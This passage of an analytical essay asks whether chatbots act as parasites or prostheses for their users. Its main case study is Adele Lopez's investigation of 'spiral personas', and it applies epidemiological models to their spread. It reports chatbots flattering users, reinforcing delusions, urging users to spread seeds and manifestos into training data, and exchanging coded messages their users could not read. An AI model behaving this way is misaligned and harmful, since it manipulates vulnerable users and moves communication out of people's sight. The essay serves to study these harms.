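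A persona or a pattern of text would gain by being copied. The best-known suggested case is the spiral personas that Adele Lopez described, whose users spread texts that elicit more such personas.

The idea that words can live off people is older than chatbots. Linguists at Leiden University, including Frederik Kortlandt and George van Driem, have described language as an organism that lives in human brains, though they have disagreed about whether it is closer to a parasite or a mutualist. In 2008, Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater made the related argument that languages have adapted to the human brain much as a symbiont adapts to its host, because a language survives only if children can learn it. On this view, languages depend on their speakers and benefit them greatly. The theory makes it less strange to ask whether a pattern of text could be a parasite, but it suggests that something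 can spread through people for thousands of years and be very good for them.

The company is the most plausible candidate for now, because its gains are easy to measure and it can change the product to increase them. The candidates' interests can also conflict. For example, a persona that got its users to post strange manifestos might spread well but embarrass the company that runs the model.

### How a mutualist can turn into a parasite

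A relationship can begin as a mutualism and later become parasitic. In a 2025 paper in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, Brown and Brooks argue that this has happened with smartphones. Phones first helped people find their way and stay in touch. Once people could hardly do without their phones, some of the most popular apps came to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. Downes (2025) quotes the paper as calling phones "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies that made the phone and its apps.

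Brown and Brooks compare this with the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Larger fish let it eat dead skin and parasites off their bodies, which benefits both. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by nipping the larger fish, which may then chase it away or stop visiting. This helps deter cheating, and it works because the larger fish can feel the bite and respond to it.

Phone users often can't do either. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), Brown says that the exploitation is frequently hidden and that people have handed tasks such as memory and navigation to their phones. Many also need a phone to reach their bank or a government service. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice can't reliably fix the relationship and that fixing it will take collective action, such as legal limits on what apps may do.

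The same two abilities, detecting the problem and leaving, matter for chatbots. Detection may be harder than with a phone. People who have scrolled for two hours usually know it, but many participants in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues called an AI objective when it had taken their side. Leaving may be easier, since several companies sell similar chatbots and few people need one for tasks such as banking. It could become harder as chatbots store more of their users' history and take over more of their errands.

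The claim that phones have become parasites is weaker than the explanation of how they could. The Open Forum article lists harms, such as lost sleep and weaker offline relationships, and benefits, such as help with managing diabetes, but doesn't weigh them against each other. Brown and Brooks themselves say that the comparison with hosts and parasites only sometimes holds. In an interview with ANU Reporter, Brown stresses how much phones have helped people with disabilities, and suggests that users ask who benefits from a given interaction.

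Whether an AI is a parasite or a prosthesis is a better question to ask about a particular use than about a whole device. The same phone can run a glucose monitor and a gambling app, and the same chatbot can explain a tenancy agreement and feed someone's suspicions about the neighbours. An average over all of a chatbot's users could hide a few people for whom it is a parasite.

### When a tool becomes part of the mind

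A different tradition in philosophy treats useful devices as parts of their users. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down what he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. The notebook does for him what memory does for her, and they see no good reason why a belief has to be inside the skull.

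They don't think that everything a person consults becomes part of their mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it has four features:

- Otto always has it and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

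Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, but consider the other three crucial. In 1998 they expected the internet to lack several of these features for most people. A chatbot on a phone does better, since a heavy user always has it and can get an answer in seconds. But it produces new text, so its user can't have already accepted most of its answers. A stored list of her allergies is much more like Otto's notebook than the chatbot's opinion of her marriage is.

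Automatic acceptance makes sense for Otto because he wrote the entries himself. It is riskier with a chatbot because the user had no part in writing its answers, and people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments often accepted wrong ones. The more automatically people accept a chatbot's answers, the less they check them, so an AI could become part of someone's mind, as false beliefs can, without being a good prosthesis.

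Clark and Chalmers suggest that, if they are right, interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If somebody changed "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook, he would walk to the wrong street just as surely as if they had altered his memory. A company that rewrites a chatbot's memory of its user might do the same kind of harm.

Defenders of the extended mind tend to emphasise the benefits. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that people have always built thinking systems that include things outside themselves, and that remembering this should change how they see AI's threats and promises. *Do No Harm* replies that models of smooth, transparent tools conceal conflicts. The critics mostly don't reject the underlying idea. *Introduction* (Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton, 2025), which opens a collection of papers on such harms,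 agrees that tools and social practices contribute a great deal to people's mental lives.

Spurrett uses cuckoos to explain the danger. A cuckoo chick gets a reed warbler to feed it by begging in a way that exploits the warbler's instincts. If warblers counted their feeding trips by placing a marker in the nest after each one, and stopped for the day at three, the chick could get extra meals by pushing a marker out. Part of the warbler's thinking would be in the nest, where the chick could reach it, so the chick would not have to deceive the warbler's senses or drug its brain.

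A person who lets an AI keep track of things can be tricked in the same way. Suppose Grace asks a shopping assistant to track her spending and tell her when she reaches her budget. If the assistant's owner earns a commission on each sale, the owner could profit by having the assistant leave a few purchases out of the total. Grace might resist any amount of advertising and still overspend, because she relies on the assistant's total.

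### Why a prosthesis can be more dangerous than a tool

Rosenberg (2026), a virtual-reality pioneer now at the company Unanimous AI, argues that AI is becoming a prosthetic that people wear, and that this makes it more dangerous than a tool. A bicycle turns a rider's effort into more speed, but the rider still steers. An AI in a pair of glasses or earbuds could watch what its wearer does, whisper advice, see how the wearer reacts and adjust the next piece of advice. This feedback loop can make it hard for the wearer to tell whether they, the AI or a paying sponsor is in control.

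Rosenberg uses "prosthetic" more broadly than it is used here, to mean anything that forms such a loop with a person. A pacemaker also monitors its user and responds, and patients benefit from it. The loop gives an AI more power to help or harm, depending on its goal. An earpiece can speak up as its wearer reaches for a cigarette if she has asked it to help her stop smoking, but a tobacco company could use the same device to tempt her to smoke when she is most likely to give in.

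Rosenberg's essay is a forecast and reports no experiments. The worry about steering still applies to ordinary chatbots, which already answer objections and adjust to what a user says. A user can put down a phone more easily than she can ignore a voice in her ear, but she may not want to put it down if she thinks the advice was her own idea.

### Help that works for someone else

Timms and Spurrett use "scaffolding" for anything outside a person that changes how much thinking a task takes, such as a calendar or a map. Scaffolding is benign if it serves the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines that person's interests and serves someone else's. Slot machines are an example of hostile scaffolding built by companies.

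They add that the beneficiary must play some part in putting the scaffolding there or making it the way it is, which excludes accidents. Suppose a planning app is so enjoyable that its user spends his mornings colour-coding tasks, and a rival wins the contract he was working on. The rival has benefited, but she had nothing to do with the app or his use of it. If she had recommended it in the hope that it would distract him, it would be hostile scaffolding.

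Early slot machines had mechanical reels, and an observant player could estimate the odds by watching them. Later machines used a random number generator to pick the result and then moved the reels to match, which let designers make the real odds much worse than the visible ones. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. A player would reasonably put the chance of a jackpot at 1 in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But if the generator picks from 60 hidden positions for each reel, and only one leads to the jackpot symbol, the true chance is 1 in 216,000, which is 27 times lower. Designers can also assign many of the hidden positions to the blanks beside the jackpot symbol, so that players seem to keep just missing it.

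Casinos also track individual players. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that predicted how much each person could lose before giving up. Shortly before that point, an employee called a "Luck Ambassador" would appear with a voucher. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to subtler methods, such as adding free credit directly to the machine.

A companion app could do something similar by bringing up a user's ex-wife when it detects that his replies are getting shorter. This would fit the definition if it kept him talking against his interests and the company had built or trained the app to keep people talking. Unlike a slot machine, the same app might be hostile at midnight and benign the next morning, when it helps him with a job application. Timms and Spurrett allow for this because they judge scaffolding by the task. A gambler who came to have fun still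 has to decide when to stop, and the casino's interests conflict with his in that decision.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has doubted that such manipulation is common with shared resources. Someone who printed false underground maps, for example, would mislead thousands of strangers at random and gain nothing, and people would soon notice that the maps didn't match. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls everything its customers see and profits from whoever walks in, and that apps can do the same without physical premises.

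A chatbot's flattery is easier to detect when it affects most users. Millions of people use the same model and can compare its responses, which is how they noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But conversations are private, so if a chatbot flattered only a few susceptible people, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, the other users would see nothing wrong.

Spurrett predicts that manipulation will probably occur wherever its producer gains more from it than it loses and some selection process can find it. Companies have unusually good ways of finding it, because they can test new versions on some of their users and train systems by trial and error. It is less certain that manipulation benefits them overall, since it can lead to fines, bad publicity and lost customers. These risks give companies a reason to behave well where people are likely to catch them.

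### Tools that teach and tools that replace

A tool can make people worse at something without being a parasite. In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016), the complexity scientist David Krakauer distinguishes complementary from competitive tools for thinking. An abacus is complementary because expert users can eventually put it away and picture the beads moving in their heads. Satellite navigation is competitive, since it gets people to their destination but leaves them no better at finding their way without it. Krakauer fears "prosthetic integration" with such tools, in which an app takes over a person's sense of direction or choice of food.

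An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that this division is too simple and that tools lie on a spectrum. Its author thinks better with a notepad and pen. Practice hasn't made them unnecessary, but the author still does the thinking. The article notes that people may be worse off after losing a competitive tool than if they had never had it, which is Leo's position with his companion app.

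A broader objection is that a new tool changes which skills are worth having. Plato's Socrates worried that writing would ruin people's memories, but few readers today would give up books to have a better memory. The IEET article accepts this point but doubts that it settles the matter. Earlier tools left people with other work to do, but an AI better at every mental task might not. Some activities also lose their value when someone or something else does them, as when an app writes and sends a message telling a partner she is loved.

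The same chatbot can be complementary for one person and competitive for another. A student who asks it for hints may later solve the problems alone, while one who copies the answers may not. But a competitive tool need not be parasitic. A pocket calculator leaves most people no better at long division, but nobody profits when they forget how to do it. A chatbot's maker might profit from a lost skill if customers who have lost it are less likely to cancel.

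### A simulated parasite

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) tries to detect parasitism by measuring how information flows between a person and a machine. In its opening story, a person can find things out from the world, which takes effort, or ask a machine, which is easier but less reliable. With each question, the machine gains information about the person and their surroundings. The person gets worse at finding things out directly, which makes the machine more tempting, until they can hardly manage without it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this parasitic because the machine gains information while the person loses an ability.

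They then build a mathematical game with a user, a machine and an environment, each of which is in state 0 or 1 at every step:

- *s* = 1 if the user has good knowledge of the task, and 0 if they have little or none.
- *m* = 1 if the machine runs a strong AI model, and 0 if it runs a weak one.
- *e* = 1 if the environment is complex, and 0 if it is simple.

The simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts bring the most reward. The chance that the user will have good knowledge at the next step is

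σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)),

where *x* adds up the influence of the user's present knowledge, the prompt, the machine and the environment, each with its own weight. A larger weight means more influence. Suppose that *x* is 0 with a weak machine, which makes the chance 50%. If the machine's weight is 6, switching to a strong machine raises the chance to 99.8%. If the weight is 0.1, it rises only to 52.5%.

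Hu-Bolz and Stovold measure how closely the user and the machine are linked by their mutual information:

*I*(*S*; *M*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *m*) log₂ [*p*(*s*, *m*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*m*))].

Here *p*(*s*, *m*) is how often a pair of states occurs together, and the sum covers every pair. If both sides spend half their time in each of two states and always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they vary independently, it is 0. The measure is the same in both directions, so it can't show who is influencing whom.

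Transfer entropy can indicate a direction. It measures how much better an observer could predict the machine's next state by knowing the user's present state as well as the machine's own. The standard formula, with *m*′ for the machine's next state, is

*T*(*S* → *M*) = Σ *p*(*m*′, *m*, *s*) log₂ [*p*(*m*′ | *m*, *s*) / *p*(*m*′ | *m*)].

Suppose a fair coin toss sets the user's state at each step, and the machine copies that state one step later. An observer who knows the user's current state can predict the machine's next state with certainty, but one who doesn't has only a 50% chance of being right. The transfer entropy from user to machine is therefore log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. From machine to user it is 0, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. The mutual information between their states at the same moment is also 0, because those states come from different, independent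 tosses. Transfer entropy therefore detects an influence that same-moment mutual information misses.

In the run that Hu-Bolz and Stovold label "machine parasite", the machine and the user were closely linked at first and then drifted apart. The user strongly influenced the machine but learned almost nothing from it. The machine's state became more predictable, while the user's stayed hard to predict. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as a machine that learns about the user only until it finds a good strategy, and then follows a routine of its own.

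A one-way flow of information is not enough to make something a parasite. A weather station takes in information from the weather without affecting it, so it does the weather no harm. Many real parasites also influence their hosts strongly, as the caterpillar virus does. A chatbot that talked its user into quitting a job would have a strong influence on the user, so it could look less parasitic than a diary by this measure.

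The simulated user is also very different from the person in the opening story, who depends on the machine for almost everything. In the parasitic run, Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the weight of the machine's influence at 0.1, so the user would hardly notice if the machine disappeared. They set it at 6 in the runs with strong influence, which are closer to the story.

Some of the result may come from the settings. The researchers gave the machine's own present state a weight of 5, which by itself would keep a strong machine strong more than 99% of the time. Its state would become predictable even if it extracted nothing from the user. They gave the user's present knowledge a weight of −2, so knowing the task now makes the user less likely to know it at the next step. The machine therefore can't be the only cause of the user's trouble retaining knowledge.

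Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have not yet fitted the model to real data, but plan user studies to do so. For now, it is a way of stating the question precisely. To capture parasitism, it would also need to track how well the user could manage alone. Researchers could then switch the AI off partway through and compare that user with one who had never had it.

### Four questions for two users

The philosophers and modellers disagree about a lot, but together they suggest four practical questions: who gains, who pays, whether the person can check the AI, and whether the person can leave. Two invented users can illustrate these questions. Ruth is a self-employed gardener with dyslexia who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that drafts her quotes and explains letters from the tax office. Callum moved to a new city last year and talks until two in the morning to a free companion app that shows advertisements.

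| | Ruth | Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Ruth wins more work, and the company gets her fee. | Callum gets company, and the app's owner sells more advertisements the longer he stays. |
| Who pays? | Ruth pays the fee, and her spelling stays as it was. | Callum loses sleep and has stopped replying to old friends, who the app agrees don't value him. |
| Can the person check? | Yes. She knows her prices and can compare an explanation with the letter. | Barely. The app has heard only his side, and he no longer asks anyone who knows his friends. |
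| Can the person leave? | Yes. She could switch to another chatbot or pay someone to do her paperwork. | With difficulty. He now has fewer people to turn to than when he started. |

Ruth's chatbot is a prosthesis. It helps her run the business she wants to run, and she would soon notice if it got a price wrong. Callum's app looks parasitic, but whether it is depends on what he would have done without it. If he had drifted away from his friends anyway and spent those nights awake and alone, the app may have made a bad year slightly better. If he would have joined a five-a-side team in March, he has lost a great deal by using the app. Callum can't easily know which is true, and the app's owner has little reason to find out.

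Whether a relationship is parasitic depends on the answers to the questions about gains and losses. The questions about checking and leaving help establish whether the person could discover that it is parasitic and do something about it. Otto's notebook isn't a parasite just because he would do badly without it.

The answers Ruth gets could also change without her doing anything differently. Suppose the company starts taking payments from a garden supplier, and the chatbot begins to recommend that supplier's compost in her quotes. The drafts would read as well as before and her fee would stay the same. She would find out only if she happened to compare compost prices elsewhere.

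## Have AI personas already spread by using people?

In spring 2025, Reddit users began posting long texts that they said their chatbots had written. In them, the chatbots claimed to have woken up, wrote at length about consciousness and spirals, and often urged readers to spread the message. Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, investigated the posts and published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* in September 2025. She argues that AI characters, which she calls spiral personas, were getting people to do things that created more such characters.

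There is good evidence that people posted on behalf of these personas, but much less evidence that the posts created many new personas, as they would have to if the personas were parasites spreading through people.

### From awakening to mission

Lopez spent almost a month looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of public accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She pieced together a typical sequence of events from the accounts' histories, although the timing and order varied a good deal.

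In April 2025, users with ordinary or long-dormant accounts reported having "awakened" ChatGPT. In May they introduced their personas on forums about AI sentience, posting a short note followed by a long manifesto from the chatbot. They stopped posting about their earlier interests. Each user and persona called themselves a "dyad", signed posts together and often described their relationship as a romance. By July, some users seemed to write nothing themselves and only relay messages between their chatbot and somebody else's. *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez wrote in March 2026 for CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, reports that one user joked about being "copy and paste bots".

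Around June, many of the pairs started a project. Some shared "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Others made "spores", which described a particular persona so that its user could restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model. Users also founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, often saying they wanted to get these ideas into the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona. She later estimated in CivAI's article that about 30% of cases led to a project.

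A few chatbots exchanged messages in a code that their users probably could not read. Lopez decoded one exchange and found a promise of non-violence, a posting schedule and a list of roles for recruits. Other personas produced plans for replacing the present civilisation. She thought these plans were silly and not meant to be realistic.

The people involved ranged from grandmothers and teenage boys to homeless addicts and successful software developers. Heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism seemed to make a case more likely. Lopez was surprised that romantic or sexual role-play with an AI did not seem to.

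Lopez thinks many of the cases are benign and psychosis is the exception. She describes outcomes ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one. But she thinks most of the relationships are parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs, including users' inflated sense of their own importance. When a reader questioned this, she replied that she had tried to write that most cases were harmless but couldn't honestly do so.

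One reader who had a bad case said that from April to late June 2025 they hardly ate, needed little sleep and felt almost invincible. They published several blog posts about a physics theory they now call basically impossible, and felt no pain when they broke an arm skateboarding. They recovered. Many of the people Lopez followed did too, often after the chatbot told them a lie too blatant to believe.

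### Why GPT-4o?

Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o. Other models could sustain a spiral persona once a user had transferred it, but she believes GPT-4o was almost the only one that produced them without prompting. She found almost no cases from before January 2025, a few over the following months and a sudden rise at the start of April. She has since dated the first known case to November 2024, according to *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Știrile ProTV summary of a feature in The Verge.

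Lopez mainly attributes the rise to an update to GPT-4o on March 27, because the two more common explanations involve changes made after the rise had begun. The flattering update that OpenAI rolled back in late April is usually blamed, but it came about three weeks too late. Users often credited ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, which arrived on April 10.

This inference relies on dates, which are weak evidence when a company changes its product every few weeks. A wave of new ChatGPT users or one widely read post might have caused the same rise. Știrile ProTV describes a more direct test that Lopez ran later. She asked successive versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and 2025 the same question ten times each, and mentions of spirals eventually rose tenfold. No user's history or beliefs could have affected the answers, so the model itself had apparently changed. But ten answers per version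 is a small sample, and a chatbot that mentions spirals more often does not necessarily recruit people.

The timing of the decline also suggests that GPT-4o contributed to the spread. Lopez noticed activity falling after OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which also draws on The Verge, reports that posts dropped sharply after the model's final retirement in February 2026. About half of the accounts Lopez had recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. She had already reported in March 2026 that about half had stopped, so the two figures may come from the same count.

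### What the cases can't show

Lopez found her cases by looking for people who posted AI-written text, so her sample leaves out anyone who had the same kind of persona but didn't post its text. The 30% figure therefore can't be applied to everyone who has encountered a spiral persona, and the cases don't show how often such personas try to recruit people.

Nobody knows how many people were involved. Lopez estimates that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, a figure TechRepublic calls uncertain. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users that spring, so this would be roughly one user in 50,000. Many of the accounts got almost no response, according to SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*.

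The harm is also uncertain, because a Reddit history can't show how a user would have done without the AI. A man who posted about healing crystals in 2024 and about the Spiral in 2025 may have swapped one false belief for another. If he also stopped sleeping and lost his job, he is clearly worse off, but Lopez could rarely see such details. She also left out much of what she did see, to protect people's privacy.

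Most later journalism relies on Lopez's investigation, including Gizmodo's account of a Rolling Stone report on the communities. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, noticed the pattern independently, which is some confirmation that it exists, although his organisation has since published her work.

There seems to be no systematic study of the spiral communities. The closest is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined the conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Every participant believed the chatbot was sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot implied that it was. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept refining it. The message closely resembles what Lopez calls a spore, and it comes from a private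 log rather than a public post. But a study of people with delusions can't show how common such copying is among other users.

Counts of "AI psychosis" don't fill the gap either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support group. Lopez considers psychosis related to spiral personas but distinct from them, and nobody has established how much the two groups overlap.

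### Altruism, mirroring and role-play

The users may have been trying to help. A commenter on Lopez's post, apparently the writer nostalgebraist, points out that anyone who believes a chatbot is conscious and in distress has an obvious reason to post on its behalf. That person may be wrong about the chatbot, but their posting looks more like misguided altruism than infection. The commenter compares Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a strange text that makes its hosts put up large buildings, without mentioning that Christians believe the text.

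Lopez answers that good motives don't rule out parasitism, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might be delighted to share the feeling. She is right that a willing host can still be harmed. But a weaker version of the objection still holds, because people choose which texts to pass on, and a theory that ignores what they believe can't predict those choices.

The chatbots may instead have been reflecting what users brought to them. In *Spiralism*, Jacobs (2026) reports that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre sees a case of the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies sound human. In this view, the user and the model drift away from reality together, and the result is not a real religion or cult. Similarly, some of Lopez's readers suspect that many users already thought of themselves as unrecognised geniuses and that the AI only encouraged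 them.

Lopez accepts this explanation for some cases. She found a few personas that opposed the Spiral and concluded that they were just mirroring their users. She doesn't think mirroring explains the rest, because people with very different interests ended up with the same themes, and mirroring should have produced much more variety. Some users were upset to find others posting what they had thought were their own private discoveries, and accused them of theft.

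Shared training data could also make the results similar. Language models learn from large amounts of mysticism, science fiction and internet horror, and a model that a user keeps asking about its inner life may continue the conversation in those genres. Lu and colleagues found that such questions move models away from their usual assistant character. The spiral persona would then be a fictional role that many models can play, and a user who believes in it would be mistaking fiction for reality.

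Output from two older models supports this reading. Lopez got spiral-like behaviour out of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the boom. In September 2023, one of her readers had posted a passage with similar themes from Llama 2. Neither model could have learned the role from the posts of 2025. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the spiral in particular keeps appearing because it is a natural image for a conversation in which every reply feeds into the next.

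Asking the chatbot doesn't settle the matter. One user quoted by CivAI had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged ChatGPT's claims. ChatGPT then told the user it had only been trying to please them. Lopez suspects that this confession was also an attempt to please, and she may well be right. A model that goes along with whatever the user seems to expect will claim to have awakened if the user believes it has, and take the claim back once the user has doubts.

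### The text as the parasite

In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas takes Lopez's comparison literally and asks what it predicts. This requires identifying the replicator, the thing that is copied and selected. Douglas argues that the replicator is the pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona, which seems the obvious choice, is more like a symptom. Like a virus, the pattern can't move or act by itself.

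On this view, a gentle persona that sincerely asks for friendship could still belong to a pattern that spreads by exhausting the people who befriend it. If personas that appear to suffer attract more help, the patterns that produce them will spread, whether or not anything suffers. Douglas concludes that people should stay on guard even when a persona is kind, but not that they should ignore what such personas say about their own welfare.

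Parasites that spread in different ways tend to differ in how much harm they do. Douglas distinguishes four routes for AI personas: a long relationship with one user, posts that reach new users, text that ends up in a future model's training data, and direct exchanges between AIs. A parasite that needs its host for months hurts its own chances of spreading if it ruins them early, but this matters much less if a single upload is enough to spread it.

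### How much harm a parasite can afford

A standard formula from epidemiology makes this trade-off precise:

*R*₀ = β / (μ + α).

*R*₀ is the number of new hosts that one infected host infects, on average, when almost nobody else has the parasite yet. If it is above 1, the parasite spreads, and if it is below 1, the parasite dies out. The other symbols are rates, here per week:

- β (beta) is the number of new hosts that each infected host infects.
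- μ (mu) is the rate at which hosts stop spreading the parasite for reasons unrelated to the harm it does. In biology this is usually death from other causes. For a chatbot user it could be boredom.
- α (alpha) is the extra rate at which hosts drop out because of that harm, and it serves as the measure of virulence. A user might drop out by having a breakdown, or because a worried sister takes the phone away.

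A host stays active for 1/(μ + α) weeks on average, so *R*₀ is the weekly spread multiplied by that time. More harm shortens the time, and the trade-off arises when more harm also makes the host spread the parasite faster, for example because an obsessed user posts more.

Suppose a pattern needs its user to keep posting. In the invented numbers below, μ is 0.04, so about 4% of users lose interest each week. The spread, β, is the square root of the harm, α, so quadrupling the harm only doubles the spread.

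| Harm (α) | New users per week (β) | Weeks active | *R*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The version with α = 0.04 does best. Milder versions keep their users for longer but recruit too slowly, and harsher ones lose them too quickly. The need for a healthy host therefore limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it. This limit is weaker early in an outbreak, because unaffected people are plentiful and the fastest-growing version gets ahead. For each active user, the version with α = 0.16 gains 0.4 users a week and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2, compared with 0.12 for the version with α = 0.04.

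Now suppose that the user only has to upload a manifesto once. The text goes on attracting people whatever happens to the user, so α drops out of the formula and μ becomes the rate at which moderators delete such texts. If a text attracts 0.1 new users a week (β) and μ is 0.05, *R*₀ is 0.1 / 0.05, or 2, even if the user is in hospital the next day. If a more harmful version leads people to write more striking manifestos and β rises to 0.15, *R*₀ rises to 3, and the extra harm to users doesn't lower it. Harm that doesn't help the text spread has no effect on *R*₀, so selection on this route wouldn't work against harmful personas, but wouldn't necessarily favour them.

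### Was anything really spreading?

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the real outbreak. According to Știrile ProTV, Lopez found that most cases arose without a shared prompt. If 4,000 of her estimated 10,000 cases came from texts that other users had spread, each case caused an average of 0.4 new ones. If fewer than half of all cases came from such texts, the average must be below 0.5, and an infection with an average that low soon dies out unless new cases keep arising from another source.

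GPT-4o was probably that other source. The outbreak looks more like an illness that thousands of people caught from the same well than like flu, which people catch from one another. Posts dropped sharply when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, even though the seeds were still online, which would be expected if the model was the source.

The estimate could be too low. A user who had read about awakened chatbots before questioning their own would look like a spontaneous case, and Lopez could see very few of the original conversations. Text might also spread through training data without leaving any trace in a user's history. A small amount of text can be enough to mislead chatbots. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and wrote up in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told users that the condition was real. But nobody has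 shown that spiral manifestos caused spiral personas in a later model, and Gemma shows that a model can produce such a persona without having been trained on the manifestos.

A reader of Lopez's post suggested comparing the spread of personas to prions, which fits this evidence better than comparing it to a virus. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, make other proteins misfold in the same way, but those proteins already had the potential to do so. A seed may likewise trigger something a model can already do, without passing on much information. Douglas also thinks prions may be the better analogy. If so, selection has less variation to act on, because copies that carry little information can't differ much.

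### Checking the predictions

The most testable of Douglas's four predictions looks wrong so far. He predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on particular platforms or among particular groups of people. He wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Press accounts from August 2026 describe much the same themes, missions and kinds of user as Lopez had a year earlier, and none reports separate strains. In Lopez's cases, a single pair often spread seeds, ran a forum and wrote for future training data, and Douglas counts such mixing against his theory too. He did allow that strains would take longer to diverge if the phenomenon stayed small, as it has.

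Douglas also expected personas to converge on features that help them spread, such as seeking continuity, forming pairs with users and campaigning for AI rights, while expecting decorative features like spirals to drift or disappear. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for this mechanism in software. Small models copied themselves over many generations, and content that affected their success adapted while neutral content drifted. The personas share the useful features, but they already had them in spring 2025, before selection had much time to act. The spirals have also persisted. Douglas had suggested that they might turn out to be useful. Their survival would then fit the prediction, but the prediction would be harder to test.

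An experiment with AI agents suggests another reason for the convergence. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents working on a shared coding project, one of which was instructed to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. The researchers had refined these instructions over several rounds, keeping the ones that spread best. Whatever the idea, the successful versions tended to develop the same mystical style, with many references to consciousness, mirrors, echoes and resonance. The researchers suggest that models may associate this style with ideas that spread. If so, the selection process drew on an association the models already had, which could also explain the similar language on Reddit even if users had no contact with each other.

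AI agents that talk to one another can also produce something like a religion with different imagery. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* describes how an agent calling itself "The Shellbreaker" founded a faith on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) classified about 31% of Moltbook content as concerning consciousness and the agents' own identity. This fits the idea that the themes persist while the symbols change. But there is no evidence that the shell faith descends from spiral personas, and the people who set up these agents may have prompted this behaviour.

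The third prediction was that attempts to suppress the personas would produce subtler ones within months. Users did move personas to other companies' models, and Lopez had seen coded messages even before any attempt at suppression. Since then, the main reported change has been a decline. Știrile ProTV describes newer models as more cautious about the Spiral, though still not immune to it. These reports would miss a persona that had learned to avoid notice, so the lack of sightings is only weak evidence against the prediction. Between AIs, harmful ideas currently look easier to block than to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission, and that harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones.

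Finally, Douglas expected harm to split into very mild and very severe cases, with few in between, though he was least sure of this prediction. No one has measured harm across a fair sample of users, and public reports would give the same impression even if it were false. Breakdowns make the news and contented users may post about their experience, but someone who loses a few months of evenings and then gets bored is unlikely to report it. An ordinary survey wouldn't find these people either, because at one case in 50,000, a random sample of a million ChatGPT users would contain only about 20. OpenAI could look for them in its own records, which it has already searched for signs of emotional use.

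## What keeps an AI's help on the user's terms?

An AI that argues well can lead a person into a false belief or out of one. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds, in about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

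The conversations reduced belief by about 20% in relative terms, so someone who started at 80 would typically end at 64. In the first of the two experiments, 27% of people who had argued with the AI dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The AI moved even people who considered the theory extremely important to how they saw the world, though only by about six points.

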